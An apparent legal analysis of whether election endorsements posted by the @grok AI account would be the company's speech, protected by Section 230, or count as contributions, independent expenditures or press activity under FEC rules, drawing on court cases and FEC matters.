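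How well the third step holds depends on how the candidate's name got into the post. If the system prompt tells Grok to recommend candidate A, the post is the company's speech, just as a form letter would be. The same is probably true if the prompt supplies only a standard, such as recommending whoever would cut federal spending most, because the company has chosen the message and left the model to look up who matches it.

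The known instructions, such as the May 2025 instruction to be skeptical and neutral, are much more general. Suppose a model with such a prompt searches the web, finds three voter guides and names candidate A. The company chose how the model answers, but it did not choose A or any political standard that selects A, and a search an hour later might lead to candidate B.

The company could compare itself to a newspaper, which publishes columns that its owner has never read. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a columnist is a person with something to say, and remains the speaker even if the paper disowns the column. If the company didn't intend what @grok said in a reply, the reply may have no human speaker.

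Nobody at the company could have predicted a particular reply, but this helps the company's argument less than it might seem, because Convovo's forced-choice test publicly documented Grok's Republican lean. The company can also intervene, as it showed with the Vote.gov notice. Knowledge and control are good reasons to hold a company responsible for a product's effects, but they don't show that it meant to express anything. For example, a carmaker may be liable for crashes it could foresee, but that doesn't make the crashes its speech.

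If an employee secretly added a candidate's name to the prompt without authorization, as someone did with a different political topic in May 2025, a person would have chosen the message. But the choice would be the employee's, and the company could plausibly deny that it had spoken.

The company could later adopt an answer it didn't choose by pinning the reply to the account's profile, paying to promote it, or announcing that it endorses the candidate Grok picked. Leaving a reply online is weaker evidence of approval, given how many replies @grok posts and how few people read most of them.

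The third premise is therefore true of some posts and doubtful for most. Outsiders usually can't tell which posts are which, because the company's published prompts are probably out of date. In a lawsuit, the company might have to disclose the prompts it actually used to prove that a post was its speech.

### AI output in court

The leading case on whether AI output is speech is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which does not involve elections. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself sued the maker of a chatbot he had used, which imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court for central Florida let the suit go ahead, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

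The company had compared its chatbot to characters in video games, which have First Amendment protection. Judge Conway wanted to know how they were alike. People speak to players through game characters, and the company had not shown that anyone communicates through a chatbot in the same way. Courthouse News quotes the judge as saying that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech."

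Judge Conway declined to end the case early and left open whether AI output is speech, although some reports treated the order as a ruling that it is not. According to an Associated Press story carried by the Free Speech Center, Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage," but also allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words.

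Free-speech advocates still criticized the ruling. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, called the result unfortunate. FIRE, a free-speech group, supported an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). The appeal needed Conway's permission because a company can't automatically appeal a judge's refusal to dismiss a case. Conway declined, and the parties later settled. *Garcia* therefore binds no other court, and its central question was never resolved.

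Mondaq's *Are AI chatbots protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts *Garcia* with a Georgia ruling from the same month that was friendlier to AI companies. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because of the company's warnings about errors and partly because the host could not show that it was at fault. The ruling applies ordinary defamation law to a chatbot's sentence, but it doesn't establish that the sentence expressed anyone's view.

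Newer cases have not settled the matter. OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defense in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, and the victim's widow was still contesting it in October 2026, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In Minnesota, xAI has challenged a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the district judge refused in September to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited too long, and did not discuss whether its free-speech claim was likely to succeed.

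On 2 October the Eighth Circuit blocked the Minnesota law while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). This is a success for xAI, but a temporary order about images doesn't decide whether a language model's political advice is speech. No federal appeals court appears to have decided that question.

### The right to hear an answer

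The users' right in *Garcia* may prove the stronger basis for protection. Americans have a First Amendment right to receive information, in some cases even when its source has no right to send it. A law that banned chatbots from discussing candidates would burden the voter who asked, whether or not the answer was anyone's speech. An advocate quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* warned that without such protection a government could dictate what chatbots may output about marriage or gender. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) similarly argues that treating AI output as speech gives a better result than letting officials choose the permitted answers.

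At a panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, described government control over the viewpoints people encounter as perhaps the largest danger. But Iorio thought only some of what developers do is expressive, and rejected both the view that everything a chatbot produces is speech and the view that none of it is. That position seems right for @grok. It would mean that a court could strike down a law forbidding Grok to favor one party without finding that SpaceX had endorsed anybody.

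### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for what other people post. Its main provision bars courts from treating a service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from another "information content provider." The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explained in MPR News' *Elon Musk's social media platform X sues Minnesota over political deepfake ban* (2025) that, as a consequence, states can regulate the people who create deceptive political content, but only the federal government can regulate the platforms that carry it.

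"Vote for A" is not defamatory, so an endorsement alone would rarely need Section 230's protection, but the reasons given for it might. If @grok falsely adds that B has a fraud conviction, B may want to sue. Section 230 would almost certainly protect X if a user had written the sentence. For @grok's sentence, the outcome depends on whether the information came from "another" provider. The statute counts as a provider anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

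The company could argue that Grok only condenses web pages and X posts at a user's request, much as a search engine shows extracts. That argument might work for a passage that @grok quotes word for word, but it is much less convincing for a new sentence and weakest for an invented conviction. A company that trains, instructs and runs the model is at least partly responsible for creating what it writes. During oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that AI can generate content that goes beyond selecting or digesting what others have written, and that such content would not be protected. His remark isn't law, but the statute's wording supports the same conclusion. X's immunity for users' posts probably doesn't extend to posts by its own model.

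### Claiming the words and disowning them

When X sued in April 2025 over Minnesota's ban on deepfakes meant to influence elections, it relied on both the First Amendment and Section 230, according to The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025). The two defenses can coexist for users' posts because X can claim its moderation decisions as its own expression while leaving responsibility for each post with the user who wrote it.

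In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok's algorithm had shown her. The Third Circuit reasoned from *Moody* that if a platform's selection of videos is its own expression, Section 230 does not protect that selection. Other courts may not follow that reasoning for users' videos, but it is much harder to reject when the platform's own model wrote the post.

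xAI has also blamed users for Grok's output. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company sued a South Carolina man who had allegedly used Grok to create child sexual abuse material, while it was itself being sued over such output. This does not flatly contradict its Colorado argument, because a company may express itself in designing a model and still blame a person who evades its safeguards. But a voter who asks an ordinary question hasn't evaded anything, so xAI couldn't blame the voter on those grounds if Grok answered with an endorsement.

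A better defense of the company's position is that the test for whether speech is protected differs from the test for whether the speaker is liable. A newspaper's false report about a politician is the newspaper's own speech, but the politician must still prove "actual malice," meaning that the newspaper knew the report was false or recklessly disregarded the risk that it was. An AI company can likewise say that the words were its own and that nobody there knew they were false. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google for defamation, and his case is testing how a plaintiff could prove such knowledge about an AI tool's statements. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines this problem.

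The difference in tests can also work against companies. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger because its website chatbot had given the passenger wrong information about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and did not need to decide whether the airline had expressed a view. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, argues that American courts should also hold companies accountable for such harms. Courts could do so without treating every answer as the company's political opinion.

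A company can't easily change its account of who chose the candidate. If it tells one court that @grok's recommendation of A was its own editorial judgment, it will struggle to tell another that the user or the web supplied the name. Claiming the endorsement also makes the company the speaker for campaign-finance purposes, with any reporting duties that follow. The company can avoid that admission by relying on users' right to receive an answer, but it then gives up the claim that it endorsed A.

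## When an endorsement is a contribution to the candidate

If SpaceX claimed a post by @grok as its own endorsement, it would be subject to the ban on corporate contributions to candidates for federal office. The ban covers contributions of any size, and a candidate who knowingly accepts one also breaks the law. Individuals could give a candidate up to $3,500 per election in the 2025–2026 cycle, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), a lawsuit by a nonprofit that wants stricter enforcement. SpaceX may therefore endorse a candidate as independent speech, but it may not give the candidate an endorsement as a contribution.

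Under the statute, a contribution is money or "anything of value" that someone gives "for the purpose of influencing" a federal election. Contributions other than money, such as free office space or a mailing list, are called in-kind contributions. They include spending that a supporter coordinates with the campaign. In *Buckley*, the Supreme Court called such spending "disguised contributions," because a campaign that chooses the ads and lets a supporter pay for them gains about as much as if it had received the cash.

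The FEC applies this idea to messages through three tests, and a message must pass all three to be a coordinated communication. Someone other than the campaign must pay for it. Its content must fall into one of five categories. And the campaign must have been involved in it, for instance by requesting it or taking part in decisions about it.

One of the content test's five categories is express advocacy, such as "Vote for A," but only in a "public communication." The other four require either a public communication or a broadcast, cable or satellite message. eCFR's *§ 100.26 Public communication* defines the term to include newspapers, billboards, mass mailings and phone banks. It excludes internet messages unless someone places or promotes them for a fee on another person's website, device, app or advertising platform.

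The exclusion dates from 2006. After a federal court ruled in *Shays v. FEC* that the Commission could not leave out the whole internet, the Commission added only paid ads on other people's websites, as the FEC's *Internet Communications* (2006) explains.

### The Musk and Trump livestream

The FEC has already applied this exclusion to X. On 12 August 2024, Musk talked with Donald Trump, then a candidate for president, for more than two hours on Spaces, X's live audio feature. They discussed the campaign, and Musk expressed support for Trump and opposition to Kamala Harris. About a million people listened, according to press reports.

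The next day End Citizens United, a campaign-finance reform group, complained to the FEC. In its summary of the complaint, the group called the event a virtual campaign rally that X had financed, and pointed to the employees who monitored the stream and fixed problems as it ran (End Citizens United, 2024). It also argued that X could not claim the press exemption, which protects news and commentary, while using Section 230 to deny that it was the publisher of material on its site. Trump's campaign answered that the stream was an unpaid internet message on X's own website. Neither Musk nor Trump filed a personal response.

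The commissioners voted 4-0 on 29 April 2025 to dismiss the case, known as matter under review (MUR) 8301. According to the FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2025), the stream failed the content test, even if X had paid for it and Trump had helped to shape it. It wasn't a broadcast, cable or satellite message. It also wasn't a public communication, because X had hosted it on its own platform rather than paying to put it on someone else's.

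In the FEC's *First General Counsel's Report*, dated 31 March, the Commission's lawyers said that X appeared to have met the payment test by spending corporate resources and that Trump's involvement appeared to meet the conduct test. The analysis that the commissioners approved only assumes both points for the sake of argument. According to the FEC's *MUR #8301*, the public record of the vote, they approved it with edits that Vice Chairman Trainor's office had circulated that afternoon, which probably accounts for the change. If the commissioners had adopted the lawyers' view of payment, it would have been easy to extend to the cost of generating a reply.

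The analysis also quotes an older version of the internet exclusion, which mentions only messages "placed for a fee." The FEC had published the newer wording, which adds promotion, by January 2024, seven months before the stream. The Trump campaign had apparently advertised the event on X, which from the campaign's side is another person's website, so a critic could argue that the campaign had promoted the stream there for a fee. The Commission did not discuss this. It might have answered that an ad for a coming event doesn't promote the recording of what people then say, or that a campaign's own ad spending is not a gift from X.

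### From a livestream to a post

Suppose @grok posts "Vote for A" during a Senate race. The post's words are express advocacy, and it probably passes the payment test because the company pays for the computing. If A's campaign had no contact with the company, the post fails the conduct test and cannot be a coordinated communication. Even if the campaign dictated the post, it fails the content test under the reasoning in MUR 8301, because the company published it on its own network without paying anyone to carry it. A has received no contribution in either case.

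This result is the same whether a person or a model wrote the words. The FEC treated two hours of Musk's own speech as outside the rule because of where people could hear it, so there is no need to decide whose speech the reply is. A recommendation in a private chat falls outside the rule for the same reason, since the chat runs on the company's own site or app.

The FEC had reasoned this way before in *Advisory Opinion 2021-04* (2021), which allowed Pray.com to post five-minute statements about faith by members of Congress, some of them candidates, on its own digital platforms. An advisory opinion protects anyone whose plan matches the approved one in all material respects. But a talk about faith is materially different from "Vote for A," so SpaceX could not safely rely on the Pray.com opinion. The facts of MUR 8301 are much closer to SpaceX's, but a dismissal doesn't carry the same legal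 protection.

The company would lose the exclusion if it bought space for @grok's endorsement on YouTube or Facebook. If A's campaign had requested the ad, the ad would be an illegal contribution. It is less clear whether the exclusion would cover a post promoted on SpaceX's own network. If one subsidiary runs the account and another runs the network, the network could be "another person's website," and an internal charge for promoting the post could count as a fee. The FEC does not appear to have ruled on such an arrangement.

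A campaign could also pay X to show @grok's post to more people. Under the current definition, that payment makes the post a public communication. But the payment is the campaign's own spending, so X would have contributed at most the cost of producing the post.

### What Twitter's defense was worth

After the 2020 election, the FEC considered complaints, one of them from the Republican National Committee, that the same network had made an illegal contribution to Joe Biden under its earlier owners. Twitter had blocked links to *New York Post* articles based on material from a laptop that allegedly belonged to Biden's son Hunter, and had labeled posts in which Trump alleged fraud or claimed victory. In *MUR #7821*, the FEC voted 6-0 that there was no reason to believe Twitter had broken the law, and 5-1 to approve the written analysis.

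That analysis, the FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2021), depends mainly on why Twitter blocked the links. It had blocked them under existing policies on hacked material and private information, which it had adopted to protect its brand and keep its advertisers. The FEC does not treat genuine commercial activity as an attempt to influence an election, even if a candidate benefits.

The labels are a closer match for an AI account because they were the platform's own words about a candidate, published next to the candidate's posts. The FEC again saw a commercial purpose, but it also applied the coordination tests. It thought Twitter might have met the payment test by using corporate resources to add the labels. The labels failed the content test because Twitter had put them on its own site, and they failed the conduct test because nothing suggested that Twitter had been in contact with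 Biden's campaign.

Commissioners agreed more on the outcomes of the Twitter cases than on the reasons. The FEC's *MUR #7832* shows that they cleared Twitter 6-0 on a complaint from a Florida congressional campaign, then split 3-3 over the written analysis. The FEC's *MUR #7841*, on another complaint about help for Biden, shows a 4-2 vote. The FEC's *Certification* (2022) records a fourth set of votes, in which commissioners again cleared Twitter 6-0 but approved the reasoning 5-1.

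The commercial defense might cover an endorsement. Commissioners Dickerson and Trainor took an especially generous view of that defense in *Supplemental Statement of Reasons*, arguing that a platform's moderation need not be politically neutral. They cited an earlier opinion that had let a business feature only Democratic candidates in an app because the business thought this would attract the most users. A company that made its chatbot favor one side to win customers could make much the same argument.

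But they attached the condition that the platform must not act "for the purpose of encouraging Americans to vote one way or another." An endorsement appears to have that purpose. The company's best answer would be that it runs Grok to answer questions, that Grok would have answered about any race, and that nobody at the company cared whether A won. That is believable if the model found A's name through a search, but not if an employee wrote the name into the system prompt.

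### If the campaign asks for the post

Suppose A's campaign manager asks X for the endorsement. The statute treats spending "at the request or suggestion of" a candidate as a contribution, and a request also satisfies the conduct test. Under the FEC's reasoning, the post is still not a contribution, because it fails the content test. In MUR 8301, the Commission went directly from a failed content test to the conclusion that X had made no contribution.

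Campaign Legal Center reads the regulations differently, arguing that a general rule, 11 CFR 109.20, applies to any coordinated spending that falls outside the three-part test for communications. It made this argument in a May 2026 lawsuit over an advisory opinion in which the FEC told the Texas Majority PAC, a political committee, that coordinating door-to-door canvassing with a federal candidate would not count as a contribution. If the general rule also covered unpaid internet posts, an endorsement that A's campaign had requested would be an illegal contribution, wherever X published it.

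The statute's text supports that reading, since its language on coordination has no exception for a company's own website. Campaign Legal Center (2021) hinted at this problem in its comments on the Pray.com opinion, where it assumed only for argument's sake that the FEC could create such exemptions. But the reading would leave the content test with very little effect. A coordinated message that failed the test would still be a contribution under the general rule, so it is hard to see why the FEC would have written the test.

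A ruling about canvassing might not resolve this for internet posts. The FEC's docket shows that the case was also still at an early stage in late July 2026, when the Republican National Committee was trying to join it.

In an older case, a court narrowed the internet exemption. Campaign Legal Center had accused Correct the Record, a super PAC, of spending nearly $6 million in coordination with Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. Super PACs may raise unlimited sums but may not contribute to candidates. The FEC dismissed the complaint in 2019, partly because much of the work had led to unpaid online posts. LexBlog's *FEC to Reconsider Regulation of Free Online Political Advocacy* (2024) explains that the exemption had come to cover "input costs," such as consultants' travel, media training and event production.

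The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington, held that the FEC had stretched the exemption "beyond lawful limits." According to the FEC (2024), the judges refused to let political committees "launder all their coordinated expenditures via unpaid internet postings." The case went back to the FEC, which dismissed the complaint again. A district judge ruled in January 2025 that the FEC had complied with the court's order, and the plaintiffs appealed the next month. The exemption is therefore narrower than the FEC once thought, but it is unclear by how much.

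This matters most if the campaign supplies text for Grok's system prompt. One of the five content categories covers republishing a candidate's own material, but again only in a public communication, so the resulting posts would still fall outside the rule. The work of producing them might not, because if engineers spend a week fitting the campaign's text into the prompt and testing the answers, the company has paid for a week's labor at the campaign's request. That looks more like the training and consulting in the Correct the Record case than like a post.

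An employee who pastes one sentence into Grok's prompt could change every answer Grok gives about the race. Campaign-finance law measures help by what it costs or what it would sell for, but pasting in the sentence costs almost nothing, and companies don't normally sell prompt edits to campaigns.

### Free advertising, staff and data

The three-part test applies to messages. Under a separate rule, which has no content test, a company makes an in-kind contribution when it provides goods or services free or for less than the "usual and normal charge." The rule's examples include advertising services, personnel, membership lists and mailing lists.

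If X gave A's campaign free advertising credits, X's ownership of the website where the ads appeared would therefore not stop the credits from counting as a contribution. X sells advertising, so the campaign would be getting for free what other customers pay for. The same goes for free use of the developer interface, if X charges others for it.

X can still treat campaigns like other customers. The FEC has let Meetup, a site for organizing events, serve political committees on the same terms as similar members of the public. So a free audio stream isn't a contribution if anyone can host one free. The FEC also let Microsoft provide free account security to election-sensitive customers, because Microsoft was protecting its own reputation.

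Engineers' work on a single candidate's stream is harder to explain this way. In MUR 8301, the FEC quoted the rule on free goods and services but did not apply it to X's staff, though it noted that the complaint gave no figures for cost, equipment or personnel. A complaint with evidence of staff hours could raise an argument that the dismissal did not address.

Either rule could apply when X promotes @grok's endorsement for free. X would say that it was promoting its own speech on its own site, which brings the case back to MUR 8301. The campaign's opponents would say that X had given away a service it normally sells. Their argument gets stronger as the campaign gains control over the promotion. If the campaign can choose which post X promotes, in which state and on which day, X has given it something very close to an ad.

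### What counts as a thing of value

An endorsement is valuable to a candidate in the ordinary sense, but whether it is legally a "thing of value" depends on a dispute between the FEC's lawyers and three of its commissioners. The fullest statement of that dispute is in MUR 8123/8182, another case about Hunter Biden's laptop.

In October 2020, Antony Blinken, then an adviser to Biden's campaign, called Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, about the *New York Post* stories. Morell later said the call prompted him to draft a letter suggesting the stories were Russian disinformation. Fifty-one people signed it, and Politico published it. The complaints treated the letter as an unreported contribution to Biden.

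The lawyers recommended dismissal and the commissioners agreed unanimously, but for different reasons. The lawyers wrote that "anything of value" called for "a broad, case-by-case application." They assumed without deciding that the letter qualified, and found that exceptions for volunteers and for the internet protected it.

In *Statement of Reasons*, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor rejected the broad reading, arguing that the phrase covers only goods and services with a specific monetary value that are available on the market. They relied on *Buckley*, which had narrowed the meaning of "contribution," and on the commercial examples in the FEC's regulation. The lawyers had stressed that the regulation says its examples "are not limited to" those listed. The three commissioners replied that this wording only allows for other things that people buy and sell.

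The lawyers' reading fits the statute's wording better, since "anything" is a very broad word. But the commissioners have a strong practical point. If every act that helps a candidate has value in the legal sense, then a letter to a newspaper or a friendly remark in an interview could count as a contribution, and the FEC would have to find an exception for each one.

Under the commissioners' test, a plain endorsement by @grok has no legal value because no one is known to sell such endorsements. If the company began to sell sponsored answers, an endorsement would have a market price, and giving one to a favored candidate would be a free service even under this narrow test. Under the lawyers' test, the endorsement could already be a thing of value, and a company that gave it at a campaign's request would have to rely on exceptions such as the one for internet posts.

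The same disagreement divided the Commission in a case about Fox. In September 2020 Rupert Murdoch, Fox's chairman, emailed Trump's son-in-law and adviser, Jared Kushner, about an ad that Biden's campaign planned to run during a football game on Fox two days later. The FEC's lawyers concluded that the advance notice was a thing of value and recommended enforcement. The FEC's *MUR #8117* records 3-3 votes both on finding reason to believe that Fox had broken the law and on dismissing the complaint. No majority had accepted Fox's defense, but the commissioners then voted 6-0 to close the file, so Fox was not penalized.

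Weintraub, Broussard and Lindenbaum, in *Statement of Reasons*, thought the case was easy because any candidate would want to know an opponent's advertising plans, and Murdoch had testified that he was trying to help Kushner. Dickerson and Trainor, in *Statement of Reasons*, judged the information too minor to pursue. The ad had already aired on a local station in Marquette, Michigan, and had been on YouTube for a day, so the only new information was the date of one placement.

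Dickerson and Trainor accepted that secret information could have a price. "Black markets are still markets," they wrote. Suppose the company that runs Grok told A's campaign each day which issues undecided voters in the state were raising with the chatbot. Campaigns pay pollsters for that sort of information, so it would probably be a thing of value even under the market test, and the three commissioners on the other side of the Fox case would surely count it. Giving a campaign such data would carry a much greater legal risk than merely endorsing the candidate.

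### Putting a price on one reply

Suppose a reply recommending candidate A costs $0.01 to generate and gets one million views, and advertisers pay $5 per thousand views. These figures are chosen for easy arithmetic. An advertiser would pay 1,000 × $5 = $5,000 for the same number of views, which is 500,000 times the cost of the reply.

The FEC would probably use neither figure for an ordinary post on X's own site, because under MUR 8301 there is no contribution to value. The cent would matter if the post were coordinated spending, because the amount of an expenditure is what the spender pays. If X had instead given the campaign advertising, the $5,000 would matter, because the rule on free services starts from the usual charge.

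Corporations may not contribute any amount to a candidate, so even a one-cent contribution is illegal. In practice, the amount would affect whether the commissioners thought the case worth pursuing. Dickerson and Trainor voted to dismiss the Fox complaint partly because they thought so little of value had been given. Weintraub and colleagues objected to measuring a gift against the total cost of a presidential race, since almost any gift looks trivial by comparison.

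Both figures are also incomplete. The one-cent figure leaves out the work behind the reply. If an engineer spent ten hours adapting the prompt for A's campaign, at an assumed $150 an hour, the company would have spent $1,500 before Grok answered anyone. It would be hard to attribute any of the cost of training the model to A, because the company would have trained it anyway to sell to customers.

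The $5,000 figure is probably too high for a Senate race, since many of the million viewers would live in other states or countries and A's campaign wouldn't pay to reach them. Few replies would get close to a million views anyway. At the assumed advertising price, an @grok reply with the average 147 views would be worth about 74 cents.

Suppose a line in the system prompt led @grok to recommend A in 100,000 replies, each with that average audience. The replies would cost $1,000 to generate and get 14.7 million views. An advertiser would pay $73,500 for that many views, which is 21 times what an individual could lawfully give A for one election. Under the reasoning in MUR 8301, the contribution would still be zero if the company published every reply on its own network.

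## Independent spending, the press exemption and who may not spend

Under *Citizens United*, the company may spend as much as it likes on an @grok endorsement if no campaign had any part in it. Its main remaining duty is disclosure, unless the press exemption removes that too. Congress separately bars foreign nationals from all election spending and federal contractors from making contributions.

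### When a post is an independent expenditure

An independent expenditure is spending on express advocacy that the spender does not coordinate with a candidate. The definition covers any "communication," whereas the coordination rules mostly concern "public communications," so the internet exclusion that protected X's livestream with Trump doesn't apply to independent expenditures. Oddly, a company may have to report a "Vote for A" post on its own network if nobody asked for it, even though the same post would probably not be a contribution if A's campaign had requested it.

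Individuals are exempt for unpaid political activity online, so someone who posts "Vote for A" from a personal account doesn't have to file a report. The exemption also covers companies, but only those that individuals wholly own and that earn little outside their internet activities. SpaceX doesn't qualify because it has public shareholders and a rocket business.

The company's best argument is that it did not spend "for the purpose of influencing" a federal election, as the definition of "expenditure" requires. Express words such as "Vote for A" normally establish that purpose, because a person who writes them wants people to vote for A. But if Grok found A's name through a search and the company never promoted the reply, the company could argue, as it could with contributions, that nobody there wanted people to vote for A.

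### The rule on corporate endorsements

The company might not have to report an endorsement at all. An FEC rule, 11 CFR 114.4(c)(6) in eCFR's *Corporate and Labor Organization Activity*, allows a corporation to endorse a candidate and tell the general public. The cost of the announcement is neither a contribution nor an expenditure if the company doesn't coordinate it with the candidate and spends only a trivial amount on any press release or press conference. The FEC treats that amount as trivial if the company notifies only the news media it usually contacts about non-political matters.

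The rule fits a company whose executives choose a candidate and then tell reporters. A pinned post reading "SpaceX endorses A" would probably qualify, since it costs almost nothing and involves no press release. But 100,000 replies urging individual voters to choose A look more like a campaign than an announcement. The company could argue that the rule's text limits the cost of press releases and press conferences but not the number of announcements.

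A more basic difficulty is that the exemption is for announcing an endorsement the corporation has made. If Grok picked candidate A and nobody at the company agreed to it, the company has no endorsement to announce. It would have to adopt Grok's choice as its own before it could use the exemption.

According to the FEC's *Endorsing candidates*, a company may talk to candidates about the issues while it decides whom to endorse. But if it coordinates the announcement with a candidate, the endorsement becomes a contribution or expenditure. This guidance is hard to reconcile with the FEC's reasoning about the livestream, which would allow even a coordinated post on the company's own site. A cautious company would follow the guidance.

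The same rules exempt voter guides that contain no express advocacy and that the company prepares without the candidates' involvement. Grok can therefore list A's and B's positions on taxes without the company having to report it.

### What the company would report

Corporations report independent expenditures on Form 5. The FEC's *Reporting independent expenditures on Form 5* gives the basic threshold as $250 per election in a calendar year. The FEC requires faster reports of larger sums and lowers the threshold as election day approaches. The last column again assumes a cost of one cent per reply.

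| Report | Spending on one election | When it applies | Replies needed at $0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | More than $250 | Throughout the year | 25,001 |
| Within 48 hours | $10,000 or more | Up to the 20th day before the election | 1,000,000 |
| Within 24 hours | $1,000 or more | After the 20th day, but more than 24 hours before election day | 100,000 |

These thresholds apply to each race separately. There were 470 congressional races in 2026, so a company could have spent $250 on each, or $117,500 in all, without filing anything. At a cent per reply, that would have paid for 11.75 million recommendations.

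Counting labor would put the company over the $250 threshold much sooner. MultiState, a compliance advisory firm, counts production costs, staff time and consulting fees toward the total. The $1,500 of engineering work in the earlier example would trigger a quarterly report and, late in the race, a 24-hour report. A company that did not modify the model might never reach the threshold.

The cost of developing the model probably doesn't count, since the company would have trained it anyway. Extra training designed to make the model favor certain candidates probably would, because the company has paid for the advocacy itself. FEC rules require spending on several candidates to be divided according to the benefit each can expect. If a company spent $1 million on training Grok to back one party's nominees in all 470 races, an equal split would be about $2,100 per race, enough to require a 24-hour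 report in each.

The 24-hour reports also don't cover spending on election day or the day before, when many undecided voters presumably ask their questions. For the election of 3 November 2026, replies from those two days would appear only in a quarterly report due at the end of January 2027.

The public would learn very little from even a timely report. For the 100,000 replies in the earlier example, the company would report the $1,000 they cost to generate, while a rival campaign that bought the same number of views through ads would report $73,500. Form 5 measures money because spending used to be a reasonable guide to how much political speech someone had bought, but it isn't a reasonable guide for an AI account on its owner's network.

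### Disclaimers

A voter reading the endorsement on X would probably see no notice of who paid for it. Federal law requires anyone who buys a public communication containing express advocacy to state who paid and whether a candidate authorized it. Unpaid posts on the company's own network aren't public communications, so they need no disclaimer.

An ad on YouTube that quoted @grok's endorsement would need a notice that names the payer, gives the payer's address, telephone number or website, and states that no candidate authorized the message. If the full notice would fill more than a quarter of a small ad, the payer may use a shorter one that names the payer and leads to the rest with one click or a similar action.

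Voters do not learn from any of this that software wrote the words. In July 2023 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked the FEC to ban campaign ads that use AI to misrepresent candidates. The FEC declined, as *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey* explains. The *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026*, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require a statement in political ads that use AI-generated images, audio or video. It would do little about @grok, whose replies are mostly text and already appear under the model's name.

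### Is @grok the press?

Newspapers endorse candidates without reporting the cost of the editorial. The press exemption covers any "news story, commentary, or editorial" that a broadcaster, newspaper, magazine or other periodical distributes, and since 2006 the FEC's version has also covered websites. A company that qualifies has made neither a contribution nor an expenditure, so it has no spending to report.

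To qualify for the press exemption, the company must be a press entity, which mostly means that it regularly produces news, commentary or editorials. No party, political committee or candidate may own or control it. It must also be acting as the press when it publishes the material. To decide this, the FEC considers whether the material is available to the public and resembles what the outlet usually publishes.

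The Massachusetts anti-abortion flyer failed that part of the test. The group had a regular newsletter and called its flyer a "Special Edition." But people who had never worked on the newsletter produced the flyer and sent it to about twenty times as many readers. The Supreme Court refused to apply the exemption.

SpaceX should pass the ownership test. Musk is a very large donor but not a candidate, and the rule doesn't disqualify a publisher because of its owner's donations. Even if Musk controlled a political committee, that committee wouldn't own SpaceX, though critics would surely point to the common control. Truth Social had a harder case in 2024, when Trump owned most of its parent company while running for president. When a candidate owns an outlet, the exemption covers only genuine news accounts that are part of a pattern of reasonably equal coverage, so it would not cover a post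 saying "Vote for Trump."

It is much less certain whether X is a press entity. In its complaint about the livestream, End Citizens United noted that the FEC had considered the question before without resolving it. Those earlier arguments concerned X's hosting and moderation of other people's posts. The group argued that even if this work made X part of the press, an owner's campaign event with a candidate was different. Both sides argued the point, but the FEC left it open and relied on the internet exclusion instead.

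The complaint also relied on Musk's repeated support for Trump, according to The New Republic's *Trump's Trainwreck Elon Musk Interview May Have Broken the Law*. That was probably its weakest argument, because the press exemption protects partisan outlets too. In 2005 the FEC applied it to Fired Up, a network of openly pro-Democratic websites.

The argument about departing from normal work favors the company when the account is an AI. @grok answers questions in public all day, so another answer about a Senate race is what it normally publishes. Anyone can read its replies, and many of them comment on the news. Nothing in the text of the exemption requires a human author.

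The press exemption is hard to apply to @grok because the account replies on any subject, including fantasy football and picnic spots, and nobody at the company reviews the replies before they appear. An editorial is usually an opinion that somebody at a publication has decided to print. If a program that produces commentary on demand is a press entity, then so is almost every public chatbot, and the exemption would extend to the AI industry.

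A deliberate endorsement would have a much stronger claim to the press exemption than an ordinary reply from Grok. If SpaceX appointed editors, had them review Grok's reasons and published the result under the account's name, the endorsement would be hard to distinguish from a newspaper's editorial. If the company advertised the account as politically unbiased but secretly wrote candidate A's name into its prompt, it could hardly call that its normal press function.

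End Citizens United objects that X can't be both the press and a mere host under Section 230. This objection matters less for @grok's own posts, because Section 230 probably doesn't protect them.

### NPR and the Washington Post

Two complaints that the FEC dismissed in 2025 show how broadly the press exemption applies to established news organizations. Conservative activists had accused NPR, the US public radio network, of campaigning for Biden and then Harris. According to the FEC's *EPS Dismissal Report*, they argued that the Democratic Party controlled NPR because NPR's donors, volunteers and agents controlled most of its board. They also argued that its commentary was too one-sided for a genuine news organization, and they alleged coordination without giving specifics.

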